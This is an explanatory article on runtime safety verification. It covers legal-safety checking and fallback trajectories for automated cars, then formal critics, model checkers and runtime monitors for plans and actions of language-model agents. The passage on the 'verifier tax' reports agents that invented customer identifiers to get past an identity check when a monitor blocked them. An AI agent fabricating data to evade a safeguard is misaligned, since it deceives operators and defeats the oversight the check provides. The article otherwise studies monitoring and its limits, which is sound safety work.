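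It starts with all the movements that are physically possible, given the measured position and speed and the possible measurement error. It then removes those that break a traffic rule. The rules for vehicles and bicycles, mostly from the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, include these:

- They stay below the speed limit, or below a set multiple of it to allow for slight speeding.
- They do not reverse or leave the road.
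- They change only into lanes with the same direction of travel.
- They keep a safe distance when they follow the automated car or merge in front of it.

Pedestrians may use crossings and walk along a narrow strip at the edge of the road. If they are already walking towards the road, the program also expects them to cross it more or less straight.

The computed set contains every position that anyone could legally reach, and may contain others. If the programmers leave out a traffic rule, the set becomes larger and the car more cautious. In CIRCA, by contrast, leaving out a threat can make the controller unsafe.

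Koschi compares this prediction with two alternatives. If the car prepared for everything physically possible, it could never pass an oncoming vehicle on a two-lane road, because that vehicle might swerve into its lane. If it prepared only for the most likely behaviour, it could cause a collision when somebody did something less likely but legal.

Pek and colleagues call their requirement legal safety. At every time *t* from the start,

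occ(*x*(*t*)) ∩ (*L*(*t*) ∪ *Q*) = ∅.

Here *x*(*t*) is the car's state, occ(*x*(*t*)) is the area it covers, *L*(*t*) is the area others could legally occupy, and *Q* is the area outside the road. The formula means that the car never overlaps either area.

### One cycle of the check

Occupancy sets grow quickly. If a vehicle travels at 10 m/s and can brake or accelerate at 5 m/s², its possible positions cover 1.25 metres of road after half a second and 5 metres after a second. Few trajectories lasting several seconds would avoid all these sets, so the method tests only the first part of a trajectory and requires a safe way out from there. In the experiments, this part lasted 0.6 seconds. One cycle works as follows:

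1. The planner submits an intended trajectory with a starting time.
2. The program predicts the occupancy sets of all relevant road users.
3. It tests whether the first part of the trajectory overlaps with any of these sets.
4. It looks for a fallback trajectory that begins where the first part ends, avoids every occupancy set and stops the car in a safe place, such as the right-hand lane well away from an intersection.
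5. If the first part passes and the program finds a fallback before the starting time, the car drives the first part. Otherwise it continues along the last verified trajectory, including its fallback if necessary.

To find a fallback, the program applies reachability analysis to the car itself, computing where it could go without entering an occupancy set. This may leave several corridors, such as one for braking behind a cyclist and another for passing on the left. The program tries the corridor with the largest area first, computing a speed profile and then the steering. If this fails, it tries the next corridor.

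### A braking example

Suppose a car is travelling at 13.9 m/s (50 km/h) towards a stationary lorry 50 metres ahead, and a faulty planner keeps proposing to continue at the same speed. The brakes take 0.3 seconds to respond and then slow the car by 4 m/s², the values that Pek and Althoff, in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, use in their driving experiments. With speed *v*, reaction time *δ* and deceleration *a*, the car needs this distance to stop:

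*vδ* + *v*²/(2*a*) = 13.9 × 0.3 + 13.9²/(2 × 4) ≈ 28.3 metres.

The car travels about 8.3 metres in each 0.6-second cycle. The fallback is to brake at the end of the cycle.

| Cycle | Distance to lorry at the start | Distance at the end | Distance needed to stop | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 m | 41.7 m | 28.3 m | Verified |
| 2 | 41.7 m | 33.3 m | 28.3 m | Verified |
| 3 | 33.3 m | 25.0 m | 28.3 m | Rejected |

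In the third cycle, the car follows the fallback from the second and stops 5 metres before the lorry. If the second check had not finished in time, the car would have used the first fallback and stopped 13.3 metres before the lorry. A late result reduces the car's progress but does not make it unsafe.

Pek and Althoff's version starts the fallback at the last moment when it still works, which here is 28.3 metres from the lorry. This avoids unnecessary braking if the planner corrects its plan in time.

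A moving vehicle ahead needs distance to stop, so the car can drive closer to it. If the vehicle ahead is also travelling at 13.9 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s², it needs 13.9²/(2 × 5) ≈ 19.3 metres to stop. The car must then stay at least 28.3 − 19.3 = 9 metres behind.

### Why safety carries over from cycle to cycle

Pek and colleagues argue by induction, which means showing that a statement holds at the start and that, if it holds in one cycle, it also holds in the next. The car starts parked in a safe place, where it can stay. Suppose that in some later cycle it is following a verified trajectory that ends in a safe stop. There are two possibilities for the next cycle:

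- The new check succeeds. The car switches to a new verified trajectory, which has its own fallback.
- The new check fails or takes too long. The car continues along the old trajectory, which is still safe because the earlier prediction already included everything the others could legally do in the meantime.

In both cases the car still has a verified trajectory that ends in a safe stop. If no later check succeeds, the car follows that trajectory to the stop and stays there. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a review of such methods, points out that this assurance doesn't require computing the set of all safe states, which would take far more work.

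### Results in recorded traffic

The researchers recorded real traffic with a BMW 7 Series and later computed how an automated car would have driven in it, so the other road users could not react to the automated car. A check took 177 milliseconds on average, well within the 0.6-second cycle.

In the first scenario, the car was to turn left across the path of a cyclist and oncoming vehicles. The program accepted the first four intended trajectories. For the next three seconds it rejected the planner's trajectories, because the car might have had to wait for the cyclist in the middle of the intersection, where an oncoming vehicle could hit it. The fallback stopped the car before the intersection. Once the cyclist had gone by, the program accepted a new trajectory and the car turned ahead of the oncoming traffic.

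In the second scenario, a pedestrian looking at his phone stepped into the road. The program rejected three trajectories in a row, and the car slowed down along its first fallback until he had crossed. However, the researchers had relaxed the traffic rules for this pedestrian to allow for his inattention. The result shows that the method can handle jaywalking that the researchers have allowed for, but it is weaker evidence about unexpected jaywalking.

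The third scenario was a lane change in dense traffic. The first fallback would have returned the car to its old lane if a vehicle approaching from behind had accelerated. The car never needed this fallback because every intended trajectory passed verification.

Pek and colleagues repeated the first two scenarios with two other planners, one of which ignored all other road users. Even with this planner, the car had no collisions. At the intersection it had to brake at up to 6 m/s², which is uncomfortable, but it stopped for less than two seconds. In the pedestrian scenario it constantly switched between intended and fallback trajectories, yet its average speed was 6.36 m/s, higher than the 6.09 m/s with the planner that took other road users into account.

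These results support the claim that the method works with different planners, but they are too few to show that the method could drastically reduce accidents, as the paper suggests.

### Test drives and false alarms

Researchers had already tried online verification in a real car at Carnegie Mellon University (Althoff and Dolan, 2014, *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*). Pek and Althoff carried out 127 driving experiments with a BMW 7 Series, using foam dummies and simulated traffic, and the car avoided a collision in all of them. In one, they deliberately used a planner that aimed for random speeds and swerved from side to side. The car accelerated to about 10 m/s towards a foam vehicle, then switched to its fallback and stopped just in front of it. In others, the car swerved onto the shoulder to avoid a simulated vehicle that cut in and braked,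 and into the next lane to avoid a foam pedestrian. The sideways acceleration reached 4.8 m/s², about half the acceleration of gravity.

In three of these experiments, the check took 13 to 26 milliseconds on a processor slowed to 1.2 GHz. This version first tests whether braking is enough and, if not, tries to swerve, which takes less computation than comparing many corridors.

To find out how often the method would intervene in ordinary traffic, Pek and Althoff recorded four drives of about 23 minutes each along a 17-kilometre route near Munich. They later checked the human driver's steering and acceleration as if a planner had proposed them. On the drive with the most interventions, the method rejected 101 of 6,157 trajectories, or 1.6%.

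| Reason for rejection | Number | Researchers' verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Driver too close to the vehicle ahead | 26 | Justified |
| Large uncertainty about the surroundings | 18 | Justified |
| Pedestrian suddenly on the road | 3 | Justified |
| Right-of-way rules missing from the prediction | 33 | False alarm |
| Numerical errors in the search for a fallback | 14 | False alarm |
| Vehicle left the mapped area | 7 | False alarm |

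More than half of the rejections were false alarms. The 18 cases of uncertainty are also debatable, because the check was right to reject trajectories it could not prove safe, but there may have been no danger. However, one event can cause several rejections, and all seven cases of a vehicle leaving the map came from a single event. The longest false alarm lasted 1.75 seconds and would have slowed the car by about 30%. Pek and Althoff think passengers would hardly notice this, but they did not ask any passengers, and the car did not brake in response to rejections during these drives.

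### What the guarantee covers

The method guarantees that the automated car does not cause a collision, provided that:

- Other road users obey the modelled traffic rules and stay within the modelled limits on speed and acceleration.
- The car detects every relevant road user and measures positions and speeds to within the stated error.
- The map is correct, including where the car may stop.
- The car follows the verified trajectory closely enough.
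- The program has no errors that make it accept an unsafe trajectory.

A run-time monitor can help check the condition that the car follows its trajectory. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (2026) examines the part of Autoware, a driving system, that turns trajectories into steering and acceleration. It combines monitoring of the real program with a proof that the car stays close to its planned position and speed.

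A car that stays parked is also legally safe, so the guarantee does not ensure that the car reaches its destination. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) proposes also checking whether the car can still complete its route after the next action.

### Missed objects

The occupancy sets can allow for measurement errors. If the car cannot tell whether an object is a bicycle or a motorcycle, the program can predict the movements of both. For areas that the sensors cannot see, such as the space behind a parked van, Koschi adds phantom road users. The car then drives slowly enough to react if somebody is there.

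The method still depends on reliable perception. Pek and Althoff assume that the car detects obstacles as soon as they enter its field of view. If the car fails to detect a pedestrian in plain view, the program computes no occupancy set for that pedestrian and may approve a trajectory that goes straight through them. A more exact reachability analysis would not prevent this.

### Drivers who break the rules

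Express & Star's *Researchers claim to develop concept to ensure 'legal safety' of driverless cars* reports objections from two British academics. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist, said that the researchers had oversold the method's real-world usefulness and wrongly assumed that everyone obeys the rules. Ron Chrisley, a cognitive scientist, argued that a system based on how people actually behave might prevent some collisions that this one would not. He added that victims' families would take little comfort from knowing that the car was not strictly at fault.

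In the braking example, suppose the car is following another vehicle at the permitted distance of 9 metres when that vehicle crashes into a queue of traffic and stops instantly. The car travels 4.2 metres before its brakes respond, which leaves 4.8 metres to slow down, and it hits the vehicle at about 12.4 m/s (45 km/h). Pek and Althoff mention a crash into a queue as a case in which the automated car would not be accountable.

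The 2020 paper already contains a partial reply to these objections. The program continuously checks whether road users stay within their predicted legal behaviour. If a vehicle changes lanes illegally, for example, the program includes illegal lane changes in its predictions for that vehicle and looks for a new fallback. Engineers can also relax the rules in advance, for instance so that the program plans for any child near a school to run into the road.

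This response may come too late, because the new prediction takes effect only in the next cycle. To reduce the risk, Koschi's thesis includes a method that identifies the stretches of a trajectory, such as the middle of an overtaking manoeuvre, where the car could no longer reach safety if somebody broke an assumption. The planner can then choose a trajectory that keeps these stretches as short as possible.

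Other approaches also depend on assumptions about how people will behave. Mobileye's Responsibility-Sensitive Safety uses common-sense rules to define safe distances and how a car should respond when a distance becomes too short. Pek and colleagues object that other road users may not behave as assumed, so the automated car could still cause an accident. Legal safety avoids this problem when others obey the law, but is open to a similar objection when they don't. *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* (2022) notes that different beliefs about how aggressively others drive lead to different sets of safe states.

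Stopping can also be dangerous. According to the 2026 review of contingency planning, a fail-safe manoeuvre might cause a collision if other road users break the rules, for example if the driver behind is following too closely.

### Too much caution

The car may also become so cautious that it holds up traffic. In a TUM press release (2020), Althoff said that simulations had shown no loss of driving performance. The recorded scenarios support this for a few situations, but the 33 false alarms caused by missing right-of-way rules show that the result depends on how many rules the program includes. Adding these rules would reduce such alarms, but the car would then rely on other drivers to give way.

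Comfort and progress can also conflict. A car travelling at 13.9 m/s takes about 3.5 seconds to stop if it brakes at 4 m/s², and about 7 seconds at a gentler 2 m/s². With the gentler braking, the program has to predict the traffic over twice the time, and the larger occupancy sets make it more likely to reject the trajectory. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) warns that fallbacks designed to be too comfortable can make the car overly conservative for this reason.

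Verifying a trajectory also takes more computation on a busy street than on an empty one. In *Anytime Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles*, Gruber and Althoff propose starting with a coarse model that gives a quick, cautious answer, then refining the model if there is time. A trajectory that passes the coarse check is safe, but one that fails may still pass a finer check.

### Simplex: a simple controller in reserve

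The idea of protecting an unverified program with a safe fallback is older than automated cars. *A Study on Run Time Assurance for Complex Cyber Physical Systems* (Clark, Koutsoukos and colleagues, 2013) traces the term "run time assurance" to work on flight control by Barron Associates and Lockheed Martin in about 2002. Their design resembled the Simplex architecture from Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. In both, a complex controller runs the machine while the machine stays within a safe boundary. If the machine is about to cross the boundary, a switch hands control to a simpler controller early enough for it to keep the machine safe.

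Engineers can verify the simple controller and the boundary before the machine enters service, so the switch has little to compute during operation. However, a switch that uses only the current state has to allow for anything the complex controller might do before the next check. Suppose the complex controller in the braking example could accelerate at 3 m/s². In 0.6 seconds the car could travel 8.9 metres and reach 15.7 m/s, and it would then need 35.5 metres to stop. The switch would therefore have to brake as soon as the lorry was less than 44.4 metres away. This would happen at the start of the second cycle, one cycle earlier than with the Munich method, which takes into account that the planned speed is constant.

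Simplex also needs a reserve controller that works throughout the safe region. This is hard to provide in traffic, where braking is usually the correct response when following a lorry but could leave the car stranded in an intersection. The Munich method computes a suitable fallback for each situation, which requires more computation in every cycle.

*SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) applies run-time assurance to a drone's software, with separate protection for the planner, the drone's movements and the battery. Each part has its own safety requirement, and the drone is safe if all three hold. Protecting only the planner would not be enough, because a drone can leave a collision-free path or run out of power while following it.

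SOTER includes a programming language and a tool that systematically tests the drone's software. In these tests, simplified models replace unverified third-party components. The researchers used a small commercial drone (the 3DR Iris) and a detailed simulator. *SOTER on ROS* (2020) connects the framework to the Robot Operating System, which many robots use.

### Faster reachability and learned planners

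Another form of reachability analysis works backwards from collisions. It finds the states from which the car could not avoid a collision if the other driver made the worst possible move. This accounts for the car's own reactions, but takes a lot of computation. *DualShield* (2026) does the computation in advance for the relative movement of two vehicles, so the car only has to look up the results. It uses these results to guide and check a diffusion planner, which has learned to create trajectories by gradually refining random noise.

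Newer hardware and software may allow cars and robots to do more of this while driving. *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (2026) presents a program for graphics processors and tests it on the Jetson AGX Thor, a computer for robots. The program ran 3.8 to 8.9 times faster than an existing one on the same computer, although the researchers had not tuned the older program. A finer grid still takes much longer to compute. On one standard problem with three variables, increasing the grid from 51 to 101 points per variable raised the time from 29 to 355 milliseconds.

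*SanDRA* (2025) combines the Munich approach with a language model, which decides what the car should do next, such as following the vehicle ahead. Reachability analysis checks the decision against all legal movements of other road users, and the program computes fallbacks in parallel. The guarantee is again legal safety, and it does not depend on the language model understanding the traffic correctly.

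Some learned planners describe their reasoning in words before they produce a trajectory. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) monitors whether the trajectory matches this description. A mismatch can reveal a fault, but the check does not show that the trajectory is safe, because a planner can describe a dangerous manoeuvre and then carry it out exactly.

*AutoAgent0* (2026) checks recovery trajectories before the car follows them, but it keeps no verified fallback. If no trajectory passes, the car brakes without the same assurance of safety. Braking is often the best choice, but it may stop the car on a level crossing or in front of a vehicle that cannot stop in time. With the Munich method, the car would still have the fallback from its last successful check.

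## Language-model planners: formal checks on plans written by chatbots and agents

Checks that work with any planner, like the Munich method, also suit language models, the programs behind chatbots. These models can write a plan for almost any request but give no proof that it works.

Unlike a heuristic planner, a language model can start without a formal domain model. It needs only a request in ordinary English, such as one for a three-day trip from Washington to Myrtle Beach for $1,400, because its training text already covers much about how trips work. It writes the plan by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text, which doesn't ensure that each action's preconditions hold, so all assurance that they do has to come from checking the plan.

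*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) proposes using large language models (LLMs) to suggest plans and separate programs to accept or reject them.

### The LLM-Modulo loop

1. The language model receives the problem and writes a candidate plan.
2. A translation step converts the plan into the format that each checker needs.
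3. Several checkers, called critics, examine the plan. For a task in PDDL, one of them can be the validator VAL.
4. If every critic that tests correctness accepts the plan, the loop returns it.
5. Otherwise, a controller combines the critics' reports into a new prompt, and the language model tries again, up to a fixed number of rounds.

Suppose the language model writes a plan in which the warehouse robot opens the outer airlock door at step 7 while the inner door is still open. A critic could report only that the plan failed, or it could point out this error, list every error in the plan, or suggest closing the inner door first. Other critics, which may be language models, can judge matters of taste, such as whether a trip has enough variety.

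A plan that passes VAL has the same guarantee whether a heuristic planner or a chatbot wrote it. But the loop can accept only plans that the language model generates, so it may end without a valid plan even if the problem is easy to solve. People help write the domain model once per domain and clarify the request once per problem, but they take no part in the rounds of correction.

Kambhampati and colleagues insist on separate critics because the language models they tested were poor at checking their own work. In one experiment, GPT-4 had to colour the points of a graph so that no two connected points had the same colour. It did worse when it criticised its own answers, because it failed to recognise correct colourings and replaced them with wrong ones.

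### Early results

On average, only about 12% of GPT-4's plans in the early tests could run without errors and reach the goal. In Blocks World, where the planner has to stack blocks in a given order, GPT-4 solved about 35% of 600 tasks unaided. With error reports from VAL, its success rate reached 82% within 15 rounds in Blocks World and 70% in a logistics domain. Feedback helped much less when the researchers gave the actions and objects in Blocks World misleading names. The success rate then reached only about 10%, because GPT-4 seldom produced anything close to a valid plan.

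Gundawar, Verma and colleagues (2024) tried the loop on 180 requests for travel plans in *Robust Planning with LLM-Modulo Framework*. The critics checked the budget, room type, transport and other requirements, and the language model had up to ten rounds. The share of plans that met every requirement rose from 4.4% to 20.6% with GPT-4-Turbo, and from 0% to 5% with GPT-3.5-Turbo. Even with GPT-4-Turbo, 143 requests were left without an acceptable plan, so a machine that relied on such a loop would need its fallback most of the time.

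### What a checker adds to newer models

Language models have since become much better planners. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) tested several of them on 360 new tasks from eight competition domains and checked every plan with VAL. They also replaced all the names in the tasks with random strings, which makes no difference to a heuristic planner. They later added newer models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro.

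| Planner | Tasks solved | With random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (heuristic planner) | 234 | 234 |

Even the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, produced no valid plan for 115 of the 360 tasks, and its success varied a lot between domains. It solved all 45 tasks in Spanner but only 16 of 45 in Rovers, where LAMA, another heuristic planner, solved 34. A good average is therefore weak evidence that a particular plan is valid. VAL can check that plan using a tiny fraction of the computing power needed to produce it. The heuristic planners also used far less computing power than the language models. A language model therefore makes most sense when nobody has written a full domain model, or in a supporting role, as in LeanPlan, where it writes the heuristic.

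This comparison does not show how much feedback would have helped, because each model had only one attempt. Two studies from 2026 measured the effect of feedback, but with weaker models or tight limits. *Towards Reliable and Robust LLM Planning* (2026) reports that error messages from a symbolic checker raised the share of valid plans by up to 16.5 percentage points on tasks needing 2 to 14 steps. On tasks needing 14 or 16 steps, all models did poorly when answers were limited to 1,024 tokens (short pieces of text). Doubling the limit helped the models with feedback considerably and the others very little.

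Ray and Goyal (2026), in *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop*, examined which part of the feedback helps, using two small language models and 50 text-based games with at most four attempts per game. The full feedback stated where the error was, what value the checker had found there and which alternatives were allowed. It raised the success rate by 44 percentage points for one model and 42 for the other, compared with ordinary error messages. Without the list of alternatives, the feedback worked hardly better than the ordinary messages. So in this experiment a checker that only rejected plans would have contributed little to success, and the helpful version did some of the planning by listing the allowed alternatives.

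The best before-and-after figures for stronger models measure compliance with rules. They come from tests of Agent-C, a system described by Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) in their survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents*. An agent here is a program that uses a language model to choose actions one after another, such as looking up a customer or issuing a refund. Agent-C checks the agent's next action against temporal rules while the language model is still writing it, and steers the model to a compliant action if that one would break a rule. On airline and retail tasks, compliance rose from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5 and from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5 also completed more tasks, 70.6% instead of 66.1%. Dantas and colleagues rate the evidence for full compliance as very uncertain because it comes from few studies in narrow domains.

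### VeriPlan: letting the user confirm the rules

VAL needs a PDDL model, which few people can write. *VeriPlan* (Lee, Porfirio and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses GPT-4 to write both the plan and the formal rules, and asks the user to confirm the rules.

In one of their examples, a family counsellor has to escort three relatives from a waiting room to a counselling room, one at a time. The second relative, B, is in conflict with both A and C and must not be alone with either. VeriPlan handles the request in these steps:

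1. The user types the request, and GPT-4 writes a first plan.
2. GPT-4 also extracts the rules from the request and assigns each to one of six templates, such as fixed times, order of events or things that must not happen together.
3. It fills in the template to produce a formula in temporal logic, then converts the formula into the language of the model checker PRISM.
4. It translates each rule back into English. The user ticks the rules that are correct and can ask for new versions of the others. Only ticked rules count.
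5. The user sets a slider for each rule to show how strict it is.
6. GPT-4 translates the plan into PRISM's language, and the model checker tests every state of the plan against the rules.
7. VeriPlan shows the user which rules the plan broke and passes the same information to GPT-4, which revises the plan.

If the counsellor takes A first, B and C stay behind together, and the model checker reports the violation. A correct plan takes B first, returns for A, brings B back to the waiting room, takes C across, and finally fetches B. GPT-4 has three attempts to find such a plan. After that, the user can change the rules or the sliders and start again.

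A rule with its slider at 100% is hard, so any violation makes the plan invalid. Violating a softer rule leads only to a warning, and the user may not receive it, because VeriPlan checks only a sample of the rules each time and is less likely to include the softer ones. One participant in the evaluation set the rule that nobody may walk without the counsellor to 70%, to leave room for negotiation. A lower setting may be reasonable for a preference about meeting times, but a safety property needs to stay at 100%.

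### How users rated VeriPlan

Twelve people each tried VeriPlan in a 90-minute session. They each worked on two of three problems: the counselling example, cooking several dishes for a dinner party, and scheduling a busy week. For each problem, they used the full system and three reduced versions in random order and rated each version on seven-point scales. The table compares the ratings of the reduced versions with those of the full one.

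| Version | Perceived quality of results | Usefulness | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sliders | No significant difference | Lower | No significant difference |
| No rule translator | Lower | Lower | Lower |
| GPT-4 alone | Lower | Lower | Lower |

Ratings for ease of use did not differ significantly. Without the rule translator, users could no longer review and correct the rules, and five participants gave up after at most two attempts because the rules were wrong. One of the five said they would have to double-check every solution anyway. Four participants could not tell what the slider percentages did, and ten wanted the model checker to suggest how to repair a plan.

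Participants in the study liked being able to confirm the rules. Lee and colleagues measured opinions and did not count correct plans or correct translations, so the study does not show that VeriPlan's plans were better. They also did not test a version with only the model checker removed, because the sliders and the translator cannot work without it.

### When the formula differs from the rule

A language model that writes formal rules can also get them wrong. The model checker then tests the plan correctly against the wrong rule, and the user receives a false assurance. Two formulas in VeriPlan's own list of templates, as printed, illustrate how easily this happens:

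| Rule in English | Condition in the formula | What the formula would allow |
|---|---|---|
| There is a dinner party on Wednesday at 6 p.m. | From Wednesday at 6 p.m., a party happens eventually | A party on Thursday |
| The robot cleans until it has finished or its battery is dead | The robot cleans until it has finished or its battery is *not* dead | A robot with a full battery that never starts |

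Translating the formula back into English may not expose such errors. If the language model turns the first formula into "the dinner party is on Wednesday at 6 p.m.", the user will mark it as correct.

Measured error rates vary widely. Dantas and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-4o translated English task descriptions into PDDL. Its output was well-formed in 96.1% of cases but had the right meaning in only 24.8%. The best specially trained model got the meaning right in 34.2%. In a separate test of translation into temporal logic with the NL2Spec tool, 44.4% of the formulas were correct at first and 86.1% were correct after users helped resolve ambiguities. The tests used different tasks and scoring, so they do not show that temporal logic is easier than PDDL. They also used older models, and newer ones probably make fewer mistakes.

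In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and GPT-5 translate plans and goals into the language of the model checker NuSMV, which then determined whether each plan was valid. For comparison, the two language models also assessed the plans without a formal check.

| Method | Undecided | Correct verdicts among the rest |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with NuSMV | 34.6% | 52.1% |
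| GPT-4o alone | 0% | 80.4% |
| GPT-5 with NuSMV | 6.9% | 95.9% |
| GPT-5 alone | 0% | 99.6% |

Both language models did worse with the model checker than without it. NuSMV is reliable, so the extra errors must have come from the translation. With GPT-5, most of them were rejections of valid plans, which is the safer mistake. The published rates imply about 13 of these for every invalid plan accepted. Ramani and colleagues also found that some of GPT-5's formal models passed verification without fully reflecting the plan, so even a correct verdict could come from a faulty formal model.

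The results suggest that generating a new formal model for each request can lose more accuracy than it gains. They don't justify replacing formal checks with a language model's opinion, because GPT-5 judged short plans from a public test set and could still be wrong about the next plan. If engineers write the domain model once and review it carefully, a validator can check every plan against it without translating the rules again.

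Dantas and colleagues discuss several remedies:

- Asking the user when a requirement is ambiguous, as NL2Spec does.
- Breaking a complicated requirement into simpler parts and translating them separately.
- Preventing the language model from producing text that violates the grammar of the formal language. This rules out malformed formulas but not well-formed ones with the wrong meaning.
- Generating two translations and searching for a case in which they disagree.

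The last remedy could have exposed the mistake about the dinner party. If one formula requires a party at 6 p.m. on Wednesday and the other accepts any later time, a model checker can produce a schedule with the party on Thursday. The user can then say whether that schedule is acceptable, which is much easier than reading either formula. But if both formulas contain the same mistake, the model checker finds no difference.

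None of these methods proves that a formula matches what the user meant. A proof would need a formal statement of the user's intention, which is what the translation was supposed to supply. Remote Agent's testers had the same problem in reverse with the English versions of their formulas.

### Can verification keep up with agents?

Dantas and colleagues reviewed 38 studies on specifying rules for agents, verifying plans against those rules and enforcing the rules during operation. They report that verified systems handle plans of 5 to 30 actions, while an agent that fixes software may take hundreds of actions. They attribute the limit to state explosion, the rapid growth in the number of states to check as plans get longer.

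The survey attributes this figure to different studies in different places and does not grade the evidence for it. The figure also does not apply to every kind of check. In the tests by Corrêa and colleagues, one of the GPT-5 plans that VAL accepted had 1,729 steps. VAL could check it because the plan was complete, each action had one outcome and a reliable domain model already existed. Many agents lack all three, and because they choose each action after seeing the result of the last one, there is no finished plan to simulate.

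For such agents, the usual solution is to check each action just before it happens. A monitor can test a rule such as *always (not authenticated → no access to data)* at every step. AgentSpec, one of the systems in the survey, takes milliseconds per rule and prevented over 90% of unsafe actions by agents that write and run code. However, the monitor cannot detect whether a permitted action will leave the agent with no permitted way to finish.

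Blocking an agent's actions can stop it from doing anything useful. Dantas and colleagues describe an experiment in which a monitor blocked up to 94% of the actions that broke the rules of a customer-service task, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks correctly and without breaking a rule. When the monitor blocked the direct route, the agents often invented customer identifiers to get past the identity check. The survey calls the loss of completed tasks the "verifier tax".

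The experiment used two fairly small language models, and nobody has replicated the exact figures, but it shows why a rejected action needs a good fallback. An automated car has a verified way to stop, whereas these agents received a refusal and had to improvise. Agent-C supplies a permitted action instead, which may avoid some of this problem. Its evaluation did not measure the share of tasks completed both safely and correctly, so its results are hard to compare with this experiment's.

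Rules about personal data are also hard to check, because a monitor needs a record of events and an agent's conversation is free text. *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (2026) turns the conversation and the agent's actions into a sequence of labelled events, which existing monitoring software compares with the agent's legal duties under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. The sequence matters because whether a message is lawful can depend on the conversation before it. Labelling the events is another translation step, and a mistake in it could hide a violation from the monitor.

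The survey rates the certainty of seven of its nine main claims as very low, often because a claim rests on one study. One researcher selected the 38 studies. The team repeated the search in September 2026 and found ten relevant works that the first search had missed, including AgentGuard.

### AgentGuard: estimating risk from an agent's behaviour

AgentGuard, from September 2025, estimates how likely an agent is to break a requirement later, whereas a monitor that looks at one action at a time gives a yes or no answer. According to Dantas and colleagues, AgentGuard learns a Markov decision process by observing the agent during operation, then uses probabilistic model checking to test requirements against this model. GRAVITAS and LISA relied on models that engineers had written or derived from the vehicle's code, but nobody can write such a model for a language model by hand, so AgentGuard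 has to learn it.

A simplified example shows what this can add. Suppose a customer-service agent has dealt with 100 failed identity checks. In 80 cases it asked the customer to try again, in 15 it transferred the customer to a colleague and in 5 it continued without verification. Customers who try again succeed half the time. If *x* is the probability that a failed check eventually leads to unverified access, then

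*x* = 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.5 × *x*, so *x* = 0.05 / 0.6 ≈ 8.3%.

If the company accepts at most 5%, the agent appears to just meet the limit when we count only the next action, but the full calculation, which includes repeated attempts, puts it over. The system could then transfer customers to a person after the first failure.

The answer's accuracy depends on the learned probabilities. An agent that skips verification in 1% of cases has a 37% chance of never skipping it in 100 observations, and the model would then estimate the risk as zero. The observations may also become useless when the company changes the language model or its instructions. This probabilistic check can give an early warning, but unlike a proof about every execution of a correct model, it does not rule out a violation.

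The survey reports results from one study of a similar system, ProbGuard, in two domains. ProbGuard learns a Markov chain from records of earlier runs. In simulated driving, it warned of violations up to 15.8 seconds ahead, with no false alarms. In household tasks, it reduced unsafe behaviour by 65% while the agent still completed 80% of its tasks.

Another source of error is the assumption that failures are independent. Suppose an agent's messages pass through two filters for personal data, and each misses 10% of cases. Both filters fail together in 1% of cases if their misses are independent, but in 10% if they miss the same kinds of data. In *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026) compute an upper limit on the probability of a violation that holds however the failures depend on one another, which would be 10% in this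 example. The method still needs correct failure rates for the individual filters.

### Perseverance: a simulated drive instead of a proof

In December 2025, a language model planned a route for the Mars rover Perseverance, which nobody could rescue if the plan failed. The rover drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December, and NASA describes these as the first drives on another world planned by artificial intelligence. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* gives the length of the path as about 400 metres, slightly less than the combined 456 metres in NASA's account.

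Human planners normally study the terrain and choose waypoints, usually at most 100 metres apart, where the rover receives new instructions. For these drives, the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) gave the job to Anthropic's Claude models, which can interpret images as well as text. The models identified bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples from orbital photographs and slope data, then produced a continuous path with waypoints.

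Before sending the commands to Mars, engineers ran them through JPL's "digital twin", a virtual replica of the rover, and verified more than 500,000 telemetry variables (data a spacecraft reports about itself). NASA says the check was meant to ensure that the instructions were fully compatible with the rover's flight software, which is a narrower goal than proving the route safe. The 500,000 figure is the number of variables checked, not the number of different drives simulated.

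A simulation like this can reveal problems that nobody has written a rule about, and nobody has to translate "the rover works normally" into logic. For example, the replica may show that two commands that are harmless on their own cause trouble together. A formal check would find that problem only if its model included the interaction.

However, each simulation follows only one course of events. Suppose the route passes 1.5 metres from a boulder, and the rover's position can be wrong by up to 1% of the distance it has driven. After 200 metres, it could be 2 metres off course. A simulation without this error would show the rover passing safely. A formal check that covered every possible position, like the one for automated cars, would reject the route. Engineers could run many simulations with different errors, but they might still miss a rare combination, as more than 300 hours of testing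 did with Remote Agent.

If the boulder is missing from the map, neither method helps, and the rover has to detect it on the way. JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance's AI-Planned Drive on Mars* shows that during the second drive, which took two and a half hours (JPL, *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars*, 2026), the rover repeatedly compared several possible paths ahead and chose one. Its safety therefore did not depend only on Claude's route and the digital twin.
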